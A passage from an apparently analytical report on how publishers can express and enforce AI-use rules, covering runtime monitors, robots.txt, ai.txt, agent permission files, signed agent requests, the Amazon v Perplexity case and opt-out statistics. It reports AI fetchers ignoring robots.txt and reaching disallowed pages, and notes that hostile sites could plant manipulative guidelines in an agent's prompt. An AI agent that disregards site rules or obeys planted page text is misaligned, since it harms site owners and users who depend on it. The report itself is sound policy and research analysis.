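| 0 | Compute `vector-93` from `article-417` | `article-417`, `vector-93` |
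| 29 | Delete `article-417` | `vector-93` |
| 40 | Use `vector-93` to answer a search | `vector-93` |

The company complies with the formula because it deletes `article-417` on day 29. The policy doesn't mention the embedding, `vector-93`, so the company can keep it and use it on day 40. The publisher can't add a rule for the embedding in advance because the company names it after receiving the article.

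Data-flow tracking addresses this by recording where content goes. The monitor keeps a list of sources for every stored object. When a program creates an object from others, the new object inherits all of their sources. Let *Sₜ(c)* be the set of sources for object *c* at the end of day *t*. For a single retrieval on day 0, the publisher can now require:

*article-417 ∉ S₂₉(c) for every object c*

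In other words, no object that comes from the article may exist at the end of day 29. In the example, *S₂₉(vector-93)* still contains `article-417`, so the company has broken the rule. This version also handles early deletion correctly, because it concerns what remains in storage rather than whether someone issued a delete command.

As with ODRL, the publisher and the company still have to agree on what counts as derived from the article. The monitor also has to observe every operation, so the record ends if an engineer exports the text to a laptop without a monitor.

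Training makes the method much less useful. A model trained on ten million articles has ten million sources, and so does every answer it generates, even on an unrelated topic. If the publisher's rule covered the model, the company would have to discard it when the first licence ended. Otherwise, the company could delete the article on time and keep whatever the model had learned from it. A separate problem is whether anyone can show that a trained model no longer contains a particular article.

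Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* explains why a more precise monitor is hard to build. Whether information flows from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs of the system. To find out whether an article influenced an answer, someone would need to know what the model would have answered without it, which a record of the actual run does not show. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, for instance that a system may not answer at all once it has received the article. This prevents the unwanted flow but also blocks many harmless answers.

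### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's paper, published in 2000, covers monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the enforcement mechanisms in operating systems. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that "no 'bad thing' happens". Every violation of a safety property occurs at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If *P* is the set of traces that comply with a policy, *σ* is a trace and *σ<i* is its first *i* events, *P* is a safety property under this condition:

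*For every σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ<i followed by any continuation is also ∉ P.*

The rule "no retrieval after the licence ends" is a safety property, because a single late retrieval breaks it permanently. "Delete the article eventually" is not a safety property, because the company could always delete it later. Adding a 30-day deadline makes the deletion rule a safety property, because a company that misses the deadline can no longer comply. Hilty and colleagues found no requirements without a deadline in their interviews, so this limit may matter little in practice.

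Schneider also noted that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this by separating events that a monitor can prevent, such as a login, from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

One of their examples has the same form as the deletion rule. A system must follow each request with a delivery within three units of time, and the monitor can only halt the system. After three clock ticks without a delivery, the system has not broken the rule, because it could still deliver before the next tick, so the monitor must let it continue. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

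Deletion within 30 days fails for the same reason. The company can still delete the article in time after 29 ticks of the clock, but the 30th tick is too late. A monitor could halt the company's system on the first day, but it would also halt companies that were going to delete on time. Basin and colleagues do not count that as enforcement, because a monitor must not interfere with compliant systems. Their revised definition of safety requires every violation to become irreparable at an event that the monitor can prevent, but a missed deletion becomes irreparable at a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

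The result depends on the monitor's powers. Basin and colleagues mention other researchers' models in which a monitor can also insert or suppress actions. A monitor that can delete files could delete the article on day 29. Alternatively, if the company stores the article only in encrypted form and the monitor holds the key, the monitor can refuse to decrypt it after the deadline, which turns a required action into a forbidden use. Neither method affects an embedding that the company made earlier, unless the monitor also controls the embedding.

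| Policy | Can a monitor that only halts the system enforce it? | What a monitor has to control or observe |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval after the licence ends | Yes | Control every retrieval and observe the date |
| No training on the article | Yes | Control everything that enters a training run, and know where it came from |
| At most 1,000 articles copied | Yes | Control every copy |
| No answer without credit | Yes | Control the release of answers, and know which articles each one used |
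| Deletion within 30 days | No, but it can detect a violation | Control every copy, with the power to delete |
| A report every month | No, but it can detect a missing report | Observe the reports, and the uses themselves to check accuracy |
| Deletion at some time, with no deadline | No, and it cannot detect a violation | No finite record is enough |
| No influence of the article on an answer | Not exactly | Block the article's text altogether |

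Basin and colleagues show that when a policy can be described by a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states), software can work out in advance whether a halting monitor can enforce it and, if so, generate the monitor. The calculation can be very demanding for complicated policies, but a publisher and an AI company could use it before signing a licence to find out which terms need a monitor with greater powers.

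### Control or observation

Hilty and colleagues describe two ways to put an obligation into practice. A control mechanism runs on the recipient's system and makes violations impossible. An observation mechanism allows violations but sends signals to the provider, whose monitor compares those signals with the policy and can trigger a penalty. Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues (2007) built a monitor of the second kind, which checks obligations while a system is running.

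Observation is easier for an AI company to accept because the publisher can't interrupt its service. It also suits the sixth demand, since the publisher's monitor can report a missing deletion on day 30. But the monitor depends on signals from the company's system. If that system reports the deletion of `article-417` but omits `vector-93`, the monitor will record the company as compliant. Both methods therefore need a trustworthy component inside the AI company, though they differ in what that component is allowed to do.

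Digital rights management (DRM) shows that control mechanisms can work in a closed system. Hilty and colleagues wrote a program that translates OSL policies into licences for Microsoft's Rights Management Services. They also translated policies between OSL and parts of two rights languages, including an early version of ODRL. OSL can express every policy in their ODRL subset, as well as some that the subset cannot.

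Their translator can even fail on a rule that ODRL can express. It converts the formula for "at most one backup" but doesn't recognise the same formula with "and true" added, even though the addition doesn't change the meaning. Recognising every equivalent formula would take too much computation. An AI company that converted publishers' policies into its own system's format could therefore accept one policy and reject another with the same meaning.

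### Data spaces and AI systems

Data spaces are networks in which organisations exchange data under shared rules, usually through software called connectors that each member runs. They come closer than the open web to meeting the conditions that usage control needs. Researchers have proposed usage control for them because a recipient's connector can contain an enforcement point. Members also know each other's identities and have contracts, so a violation can have consequences. But just as a newspaper's server can't control an article after sending it, a recipient's connector can't control data after the recipient exports it to an ordinary database.

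An AI company could apply the same idea to retrieval by putting an enforcement point between its index and its model. Each time the search software selected a passage, the enforcement point would request a decision before the model received the text. The decision would depend on attributes such as the licence's end date, the type of user and the use category. XACML can already express such a policy, and a UCON attribute could count each use for payment. When a licence ended, the article would disappear from new answers even if a copy remained in storage.

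This would give the company a reliable way to keep its promises on the second and fifth demands and part of the sixth. It would also take fairly little extra work, since it only adds one check to an existing step. But the publisher would still have to trust the company to send every passage through the enforcement point. A contract could require an outside audit of the system, although that would reveal how the company's product works.

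Training is harder to control because removing an article partway through a run does not undo its effect on the model. An enforcement point could check each article before it entered a training run, and an ongoing UCON check could remove an article if its licence ended during the run. But by then the article might already have changed the model's parameters. The company could continue with the altered model or return to a version saved before the article was used, which would lose all the training since then. A publisher that wants to avoid this has to decide whether to permit the use before the run begins, while the monitor can still keep the article out.

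## Agent actions: reading for a user, acting for a user

A crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, so a site can address its rules to that company, but an agent visits because a particular person asked for something. Suppose a reader asks an agent to summarise the local newspaper's review of a new play and then to book two seats through the newspaper's ticket shop. The agent reads the review, summarises it, keeps the text until the task is finished, logs in with the reader's account and pays. If it works in the reader's browser, the newspaper's server may record one ordinary visit by a subscriber. Robots.txt has no separate terms for these steps, and AIPREF's `ai-use` category covers the summary at most.

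### Four kinds of agent access

The eighth demand is that a user's agent may read a page but not log in, make purchases or copy in bulk. How hard this is to express depends on how the agent reaches the site.

The simplest case is live retrieval, in which a user's question makes a chatbot's servers fetch a page. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's Claude-User work this way. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the fetchers behind the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers. They found no sign that any of the fetchers ran the scripts on a page. Such fetchers could hardly complete a purchase on most modern sites, so the limit on copying matters more here. Live retrieval fetches grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, and an audit that Chen and colleagues cite found that one question can trigger 10 to 40 of them.

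A browsing agent, such as the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, works inside the user's session with whatever access the user already has. A rule against agents logging in doesn't restrict the agent if the user has already logged in, so the site needs a rule about what an agent may do on the pages behind the login.

Some agents also place orders or make payments, which sites often want to allow only under certain conditions. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that may check whether seats are available but needs the user's approval before it pays. To express this rule, a policy language needs a term for buying and a way to require the user's confirmation.

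An agent can also pass what it reads to other agents. If a site limits each agent to ten articles, a coordinating program can still collect 1,000 by sending 100 agents. To prevent this, the site would have to set one limit for all the agents working for the same user or company, and identify those agents.

### User-triggered fetchers and robots.txt

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a fetch that a user triggers. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits, PPC Land reports. Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher, Perplexity-User. Anthropic states that all three of its bots follow robots.txt. xAI takes no position in its documentation, according to Chen and colleagues.

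The robots.txt standard defines rules for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. This leaves open whether its rules apply to those fetches. A site can write a `Disallow` rule for ChatGPT-User, but one company can defensibly obey that kind of rule while another defensibly ignores it.

Chen and colleagues tested these positions by running two websites with unguessable codes on the pages. They asked each service for the codes between 15 September and 10 November 2026 and logged every request. For 99.9 per cent of its page requests, Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested it. The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file, but their evidence on xAI is weaker. Its fetcher uses the name of an ordinary browser, so they could not have attributed a robots.txt request to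 it. The file on both sites allowed everything, so the researchers could not test whether Claude-User obeys a ban.

Observations of real sites suggest that bans often fail. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it. PPC Land, writing about data from the vendor TollBit, cautions against comparing fetchers by their number of violations. An agent that no site has named in robots.txt cannot break a rule, so a low count may only mean that few site owners have heard of it.

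A publisher that wants to be certain can have its server refuse the request. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, finds that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt and recommends that sites return an error based on the fetcher's name. This works only against fetchers that identify themselves, and it tends to leave a site with a robots.txt that contradicts what its server does. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 62 per cent of sites that disallow a user-triggered fetcher in robots.txt still deliver pages to it, and that 88 per cent of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher. Even an agent that reads robots.txt carefully will therefore often be wrong about what the site allows.

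### ai.txt: fourteen verbs for content

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ai.txt*, proposed a richer language in the style of robots.txt. A rule names an agent, a path, an element on the page and one or more actions:

```
User-agent: *
  Path: /reviews/ html
    Element: p
      Disallow: Train Summarize
    Element: img
      Disallow: Manipulate
```

This file forbids training on or summarising the paragraphs of a review, and editing the pictures. The language has 14 actions: analyze, cite, clip, describe, evaluate, extract, index, manipulate, rephrase, return, summarize, train, transcribe and translate. Song and colleagues chose these by collecting candidate verbs from language models and from 3,592 web pages about tools for agents, then removing the vague ones by hand. Besides `Disallow`, a site can write `Guide`, which permits an action and adds an instruction in ordinary language,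 such as how to summarise an article.

The language's verbs describe what an AI system does with content it already has. None covers clicking, submitting a form, logging in or buying, and the language has no way to limit quantity. It is therefore far more detailed than AIPREF about summaries and translations, but no better at expressing most of the eighth demand.

Some of the definitions would also lead agents to different decisions. *ai.txt* defines describing a text as explaining its surface meaning, and summarising it as reflecting its deeper meaning. An agent that tells a user what a review is about could be doing either. Agents could also differ over `Crop`, an editing verb that the introductory example forbids but that is not among the 14 actions. `Disallow: Cite` forbids naming the source, but an owner who wants credit has no direct way to require it. The grammar allows only letters,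 digits and underscores in an agent's name, which excludes the main fetchers, `ChatGPT-User` and `Claude-User`, because their names contain hyphens.

Song and colleagues offer two ways to comply. A developer can convert the file to XML and have the agent's software check it before each action. This reliably blocks forbidden actions if the software classifies them correctly. Alternatively, the agent can put the rules into the model's prompt. In preliminary experiments with the second method, OpenAI's GPT-4o committed few violations, but Song and colleagues give no figures and call for tests with ambiguous and adversarial instructions. Confusingly, Cardillo (2026) submitted a separate proposal, *ai-txt*, to the IETF under almost the same name.

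### Rules for buttons and forms

The proposal that fits the eighth demand best is the one by Marro and colleagues. A site publishes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, whose rules combine a verb with a selector, the notation that web designers use to pick out parts of a page. The newspaper in the opening example could include these rules:

```json
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "article",
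    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit": {
      "max_requests": 20, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#login",
    "allowed": false },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
]
```

An agent may read up to 20 articles an hour but may not submit the login form. It may press the button that buys tickets once a person has confirmed. To forbid purchases altogether, the newspaper would change the last rule to `"allowed": false`.

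Most agents of this kind control a browser through a software driver, which can look up the rule before it passes on a click, so the decision doesn't depend on how the model interprets anything. But the rule covers only one button, when the newspaper cares about any purchase. If a designer adds a second button called `#buy-again` and forgets to update the file, an agent can complete the purchase without breaking a rule. Marro and colleagues also do not specify whether the limit of 20 articles applies to each agent, user or company.

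The file can contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on messaging other users, for behaviour that no single button represents. The agent's developer puts these into the model's prompt. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use the guidelines to manipulate the agent, so developers should treat them as untrusted text, even though the agent is also supposed to follow them.

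The file cannot enforce its rules. Marro and colleagues built a library that lets agents apply the rules and a tool that writes the file for a site, which shows that the format is practical but not that companies will adopt it. They expect it to suit shops, booking services and documentation sites. They think it is less suited to sites that depend on advertising, as much of the news industry does, because even a well-behaved agent does not look at advertisements.

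### Who is asking: signed requests

All of these rules depend on the agent to apply them. A site that wants to apply a rule itself, such as "agents may not buy", must first recognise agents. Names are not enough, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User or Chrome. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, under browser names and from more than a thousand networks, so a site could not have identified it by name or address.

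The main remedy is for agents to sign their requests using an IETF protocol called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which proves who operates the agent. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the IETF's working group adopted the protocol as a standards-track document on 1 September 2026. By design, the protocol does not cover the agent's purpose, what it may do or which user it represents.

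Whether an agent benefits from identifying itself depends on how sites respond. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* compared an unknown bot with one that called itself ChatGPT-User without proof. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot 0.9 per cent of the time and the supposed ChatGPT-User 27 per cent of the time. The study also sent Anthropic's real fetcher to pages that had refused an unverified Claude-User, and concluded that most of those pages had rejected the unproven claim, not the agent. Verified identity can therefore help an agent on sites that allow agents, but on sites that don't, it only makes the agent easier to refuse. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks agents by default on pages of new domains that carry advertising.

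### terms.txt: signed purposes and delegated access

Chowdhury's terms.txt builds on Web Bot Auth. It separates an agent that a service operates, such as a chatbot's fetcher, from an agent that a particular user has delegated, which should have the access that user has paid for. A site publishes terms for each path and purpose. For its subscriber-only pages, the newspaper could write:

```
Path: /subscribers/
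Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: train-ai  deny
Purpose: agent     charge 0.02 USD/request use=reference delegation=read:subscribers
```

A subscriber's agent would read these pages as follows:

1. Before the visit, the subscriber's identity provider issues a token. It is valid for one agent operator, one site, one scope (`read:subscribers`) and a limited time, and it identifies the subscriber only by a pseudonym.
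2. The agent requests a page and declares its purpose as `agent` and its use as `reference`. The signature covers both declarations, the token and a payment voucher.
3. The site checks the signature, the token, its own terms and the payment. It also checks that nobody has copied and resent an earlier request.
4. If everything is in order, the site delivers the page with a signed receipt. Otherwise it returns an error, which can include the price.

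The agent never needs the subscriber's password, so a site could forbid all agents to use its login page and still let a subscriber's agent read. A plain list of allowed and forbidden paths cannot do this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) had suggested a similar approach for robots.txt, in which a site would direct a generic `AgentBot` to a separate entrance where agents could present their credentials.

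Chowdhury wrote about 600 lines of code and measured the delay the checks add. It ranged from 0.20 milliseconds for verifying identity alone to 0.65 milliseconds for a paid request, so the delay is unlikely to deter anyone. The measurements come from a single machine that sent requests to itself. They do not show whether AI companies would sign, and Chowdhury proposes that large publishers test this on real traffic.

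The language has its own gaps. The purpose `agent` covers both reading an article and buying a ticket. A site could invent a scope such as `buy:tickets`, but no shared list defines what it permits. A fee per request discourages bulk copying but sets no limit. An operator can validly sign a false declaration of purpose, as Chowdhury acknowledges, though the signature makes it possible to hold the operator to what it declared.

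The most awkward gap concerns browsing agents. Human readers' browsers do not sign requests, so an agent that uses the reader's browser doesn't either. A site that sets `Unsigned: allow` treats that agent as a person, while `Unsigned: challenge`, read literally, turns away both the agent and human readers.

| Part of the eighth demand | robots.txt | ai.txt | agent-permissions.json | terms.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
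| Agents may read | Yes, by path | Yes, by not forbidding it | Yes | Yes, by path and purpose |
| No logging in | Only by closing the login page | No | Yes | Only by closing the login page; delegated reading works without it |
| No buying | Only by closing the checkout | No | Yes, or only with a person's approval | Only by closing the checkout |
| No bulk copying | No | No | A rate limit, with no rule on whose requests count | A price per request, but no limit |
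| The site can tell who is asking | No | No | No | Yes, if the agent signs |

None of the four controls what happens when one agent hands a page to another. A terms.txt token does not work for a different operator, so the second agent cannot use the first one's token to get the page, but it doesn't need to if the first agent has already given it the text.

### The user's tool or the company's service

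The technical proposals reflect a dispute about whether an agent has to follow a site's rules at all. People who regard the agent as the user's tool compare it to a browser. A reader may enlarge a page's text, block its advertisements or have a screen reader speak it aloud, all without the site's approval of the software. They argue that an agent that reads the page and reports its contents performs the same kind of service. If sites could exclude it, they could also choose which browsers and accessibility tools their visitors use, and a shop could block any software that compares its prices with a rival's.

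People who regard the agent as a company's service reply that it works differently from a browser. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity chooses the model, profits from the product and can change how every copy of it behaves. On this view, a company that acts on thousands of people's instructions at once should follow a site's terms like any other business that deals with the site.

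How a service handles the page after fetching it is a better guide than either analogy. Chen and colleagues put several codes on one page, then asked about the first code from one account and about another code from a different customer's account. In every completed trial, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second question without requesting the page again, so they were reusing a copy fetched for another customer. A browser's cache does not share pages between users in this way. The argument that these fetchers are merely the user's tool, which OpenAI uses to justify exempting ChatGPT-User from robots.txt, is therefore weak. It would be stronger if each copy served only the person who asked for it. Google's developer service came closer to this, because it fetched the page again for every question.

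The tool argument is much stronger for an agent that works in one user's session and leaves the results there. Even then, it does not free anyone from the site's terms, because if the agent is only a tool, the user is the visitor, and the terms bind the user as far as they bind any visitor. The subscription database that limits its licence to "human use" relies on this. But the user never sees a file like `agent-permissions.json`, so a developer that accepts the tool argument should have its agent show the user any rule the agent is about to break.

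### Amazon v Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account, view products and start purchases. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. Both laws penalise accessing a computer without authorisation. Comet had permission from Amazon's customers but not from Amazon.

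Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords, as Jones Day (2026) explains. In early 2026 a federal district court in California accepted Amazon's argument and granted a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

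On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It held that when a customer gives the assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to succeed under either law. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations had supported Perplexity, and the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again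 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now goes back to the district court.

The ruling is a clear victory for the view that an agent is the user's tool, but its scope is narrow. As Ropes & Gray (2026) point out, the court ruled on two hacking laws, at a preliminary stage and on the facts presented. It did not decide whether a shop's terms of use bind the customer or whether an agent's summary infringes copyright. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes further than the ruling supports when it concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Comet also runs on the user's computer, so the court's reasoning may not extend to fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, whose requests come from a company's servers.

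The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve an agent it can recognise. But if the law treats the agent's visit as the user's own, Perplexity has little legal reason to make Comet recognisable, and signing its requests would mainly help Amazon block it. Rules that depend on signatures will therefore work best where sites give signed agents something unsigned ones cannot get, such as access to a subscriber's articles without the subscriber's password.

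## Authority and conflict: who may speak for a work and which statement prevails

A signed request can prove to a site which company operates an agent, but AI companies have no comparable way to find out who wrote a site's rules or whether that person had any right to make them. This question of authority is separate from which statement prevails when two conflict. Two photographers with equal authority can disagree about a picture they own jointly, and a hosting company with no rights in the picture can make the only statement about it.

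### Four parties and one photograph

Several parties could state a preference about training on a portrait published on a newspaper's website: the photographer who holds the copyright, the agency that licenses the picture, the newspaper that controls the page, and the hosting company that may generate the site's robots.txt file. But `train-ai=n` in that file shows only that the preference came from the server. Keller and Thomson warn recipients not to assume more, because the apparent source may be passing on someone else's preference or a combination of several. They allow for a method of identifying and authenticating the declaring party but do not define one.

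ODRL and RSL at least have a field for a name. An ODRL offer must identify its assigner. An RSL publisher can add `<legal type="attestation">true</legal>` to affirm that it owns, administers or may assert the rights, but a site that had copied the portrait without permission could add the same line. RSL also has an optional `proof` field for links to cryptographic evidence, such as an entry in an official rights registry, but most photographs have no such entry.

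Creators on large platforms often have no say in the site's robots.txt file. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) note in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* that a site's administrator usually controls this file and may not let creators express their preferences fully, or at all. *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, a paper for the same workshop, warned that a site-wide file could reduce individual preferences to one norm. It identified a particular danger where the platform's owner also develops AI models, because the same company then controls the file and has an interest in what it allows.

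HTTP offers a partial remedy. Illyes and Thomson describe how a program that uploads a photograph could send a `Content-Usage` header with it, and the server could repeat that header whenever it delivered the photograph. The platform would still have to update its software and choose to pass the header on.

In the EU, a reservation has to come from the rightholder, and Keller points out that many site owners are not rightholders. An agency can sometimes make the reservation on the rightholder's behalf. Lawenda reports that in the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the picture agency's reservation to the photographer, with the agency acting as a licensee under a contract. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning would cover a software company that preselects a setting for thousands of shops. Those shops may display product photographs that belong to manufacturers, so even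 the shopkeeper may lack the authority to reserve rights in them.

### Who sets the opt-outs

Such preselected settings matter a great deal. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled all the domains that Common Crawl had recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 published an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

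To find out who had set each opt-out, Lawenda compared the sites' robots.txt files with the templates of known vendors and looked for identical files on different sites. Lawenda counted an opt-out as a vendor default if the vendor's template opts out of AI training unless the customer changes it. Vendor defaults accounted for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71 per cent on the Slovak list and 15 to 20 per cent on the others.

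Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from the shop platform Shoptet. Its settings allow search, leave AI answers unset and refuse training, which puts `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` in a shop's robots.txt. Archived copies show that the line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between captures in August and September 2026. A trial shop opened in November had the same values preselected. Without this template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

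Site owners rarely change a platform's default opt-out setting, whether it is on or off. About 60 per cent of the Czech shops that use Shoptet's template carry the refusal, and 95 per cent of Polish shops on the IdoSell platform carry a similar default. Few owners switch the opt-out on when they have to do it themselves. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file is used on at most 2.1 per cent of the sites Cloudflare serves in any of the five countries, and Squarespace's setting is on for 0.19 per cent of its live sites.

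National law seems to explain opt-out patterns less than platforms do. The Czech statute requires machine-readable means for online content and the Slovak one prescribes no form, yet the two countries have nearly the same pattern because the Shoptet platform serves both. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 84 to 90 per cent of the difference between these countries and Germany. This is an association, and the model probably overstates the platform's effect because it identifies the platform from the same file that contains the opt-out.

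The study also found that TDMRep was the primary mechanism for at most 1.73 per cent of opt-outs in any country. Content Signals accounted for 81 per cent of Czech opt-outs and 75 per cent of Slovak ones, largely because of Shoptet. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google's John Mueller said in July that, as far as he knew, these signals had "no effects whatsoever for any crawler or LLM". A shopkeeper may therefore have an opt-out that somebody else chose and that no major crawler reads. The opt-out might still be a valid reservation, since the law does not make its validity depend on whether a particular company supports its format.

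Lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and its archive therefore rarely includes sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the public register of all 493,505 Slovak domains. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30 per cent opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore understated the opt-out rate by about a third. Almost all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot.

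Vendor defaults made up only 30 per cent of opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71 per cent on the Slovak list, while files written for a single site made up 47 per cent of the sample's opt-outs. The highest figures for vendor defaults are therefore probably too high, though only Slovakia publishes a register that allows this check. Not all of the single-site files reflect an owner's decision either, because 43 per cent of them were labelled as software-generated during validation.

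The law has not settled whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision. Lawenda compares three designs that a vendor could choose: setting a default and disclosing it to the owner, asking the owner when they set up the site, or setting no default. Asking the owner produces the best evidence that somebody decided. A disclosed default protects more sites, including those whose owners would never act, but it also opts out owners who would like AI systems to learn from their pages.

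### Rules for places and rules for works

The ninth demand, that a work's terms should also apply to copies elsewhere, makes authority harder to establish. A copy of the portrait on another site falls under that site's robots.txt, so the photographer would have to persuade the operator of every site hosting a copy to add the same rule.

Metadata inside a file is attached to the work, or at least to one copy of it. RSL requires an embedded licence to include a stable web address that identifies the file wherever someone later finds it. But Nottingham and Krishnan report that many sites strip metadata from pictures to make them load faster or to protect privacy. Someone who copies three paragraphs into a forum post also unintentionally leaves the terms behind.

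With a registry, a developer computes the fingerprint of each file it has collected and uses it to look up the owner's terms, so the lookup does not depend on metadata. An owner can also change the terms in one place, which is impossible with metadata in files that people have already downloaded.

Matching works by fingerprint is difficult. A strict fingerprint may fail to recognise a cropped or recoloured photograph. A looser one may treat two photographers' pictures of the same goal as a single work, and one photographer's refusal could then unintentionally apply to both. Text is harder still, because a lightly edited article may have a different fingerprint even though it is recognisably the same article.

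The operator of a registry also has to decide whose declarations to accept. Illyes and Thomson describe a registry as a database that links each preference to a content identifier and to a means of identifying the declaring party. That goes further than robots.txt, but identifying a person doesn't prove that the person owns the work. If a photographer and an agency register the same picture with different terms, the registry needs a procedure for resolving the dispute.

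Registries already work for commercial music, photographs and video, where there are comparatively few parties and they know each other. Workshop participants said that applying registries to the whole internet had proved problematic, and agreed to leave both registries and the authentication of content owners out of the IETF's initial work. Registries can also shut down. Keller reports that Spawning's Do Not Train registry for artists ended after the company apparently ceased operations in summer 2025. A central registry of the kind the European Commission has been studying would be less likely to shut down, but it would face the same problems of matching and proof.

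### Contradictions within one file

A crawler that has collected several statements needs a rule for deciding which one prevails when they conflict. Contradictions inside a single file usually come from one author who meant something coherent. If a newspaper refuses training for its whole site but allows it for the press kit, for example, a reader would take the permission as an exception to the general rule.

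AIPREF's robots.txt lines follow the longest-match rule, so the line with the longest matching path applies. If two lines have the same path and conflict, the refusal prevails, whereas `Allow` prevails over `Disallow` in a similar tie. If the same label appears twice within a line, software keeps the last value, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` permits training, but the same two preferences on separate lines with the same path refuse it.

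RSL also prefers the narrower scope and ignores the order of the elements. If a term both permits and prohibits the same use within that scope, the prohibition prevails. This works for the press kit, but the specification is less clear when the uses themselves differ in breadth. An owner who wants to allow retrieval and no other AI use might write:

```xml
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
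  <prohibits type="usage">ai-all</prohibits>
</license>
```

Two rules in the RSL Technical Steering Committee's specification appear to conflict when a licence permits retrieval but prohibits a broader use that includes it. The general rule gives precedence to the declaration with the more constrained use, which suggests that retrieval is allowed. The definition of `<prohibits>` gives prohibitions precedence whenever both elements concern the same type, here `usage`, which suggests that retrieval is prohibited. The specification's instruction to interpret licences conservatively favours the prohibition. The owner can avoid the conflict by leaving out the prohibition, because a list of permitted uses already excludes all others.

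ODRL has no preference for the narrower rule. The author chooses a value for the policy's `conflict` property, and the W3C defines three:

- `perm`: the permission overrides the prohibition
- `prohibit`: the prohibition overrides the permission
- `invalid`: the conflict voids the entire policy

The default is `invalid`, so if the newspaper omits the property, its exception for the press kit voids the refusal for every other page too. With `perm`, the policy works as the newspaper intended. With `prohibit`, the exception has no effect.

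Every XACML policy must name a combining algorithm, which settles conflicts between its rules. Under "deny-overrides", one applicable refusal is enough to block use of the press kit, whereas "permit-overrides" lets the press kit's permission prevail. "First-applicable" uses the first rule that applies, so the newspaper would list the press kit's permission before the general refusal. In XACML and ODRL, a policy's author can also avoid the conflict by excluding the press kit from the general refusal.

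### Contradictions between sources

Now suppose the press kit contains a PDF of portraits by a freelance photographer, who has used the file's metadata to refuse AI training. The newspaper's statement and the photographer's are both clear, but they conflict.

AIPREF combines sources separately for each use category. If any source contains a refusal, the result is a refusal. If none does and at least one contains a permission, the result is a permission. Otherwise the result is unknown. So the photographer's refusal prevails over the press-kit exception if the crawler has read it. A recipient processes only the methods it has implemented, and AIPREF has none yet for PDFs. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would find a permission, so two companies that follow the drafts could treat the same file differently.

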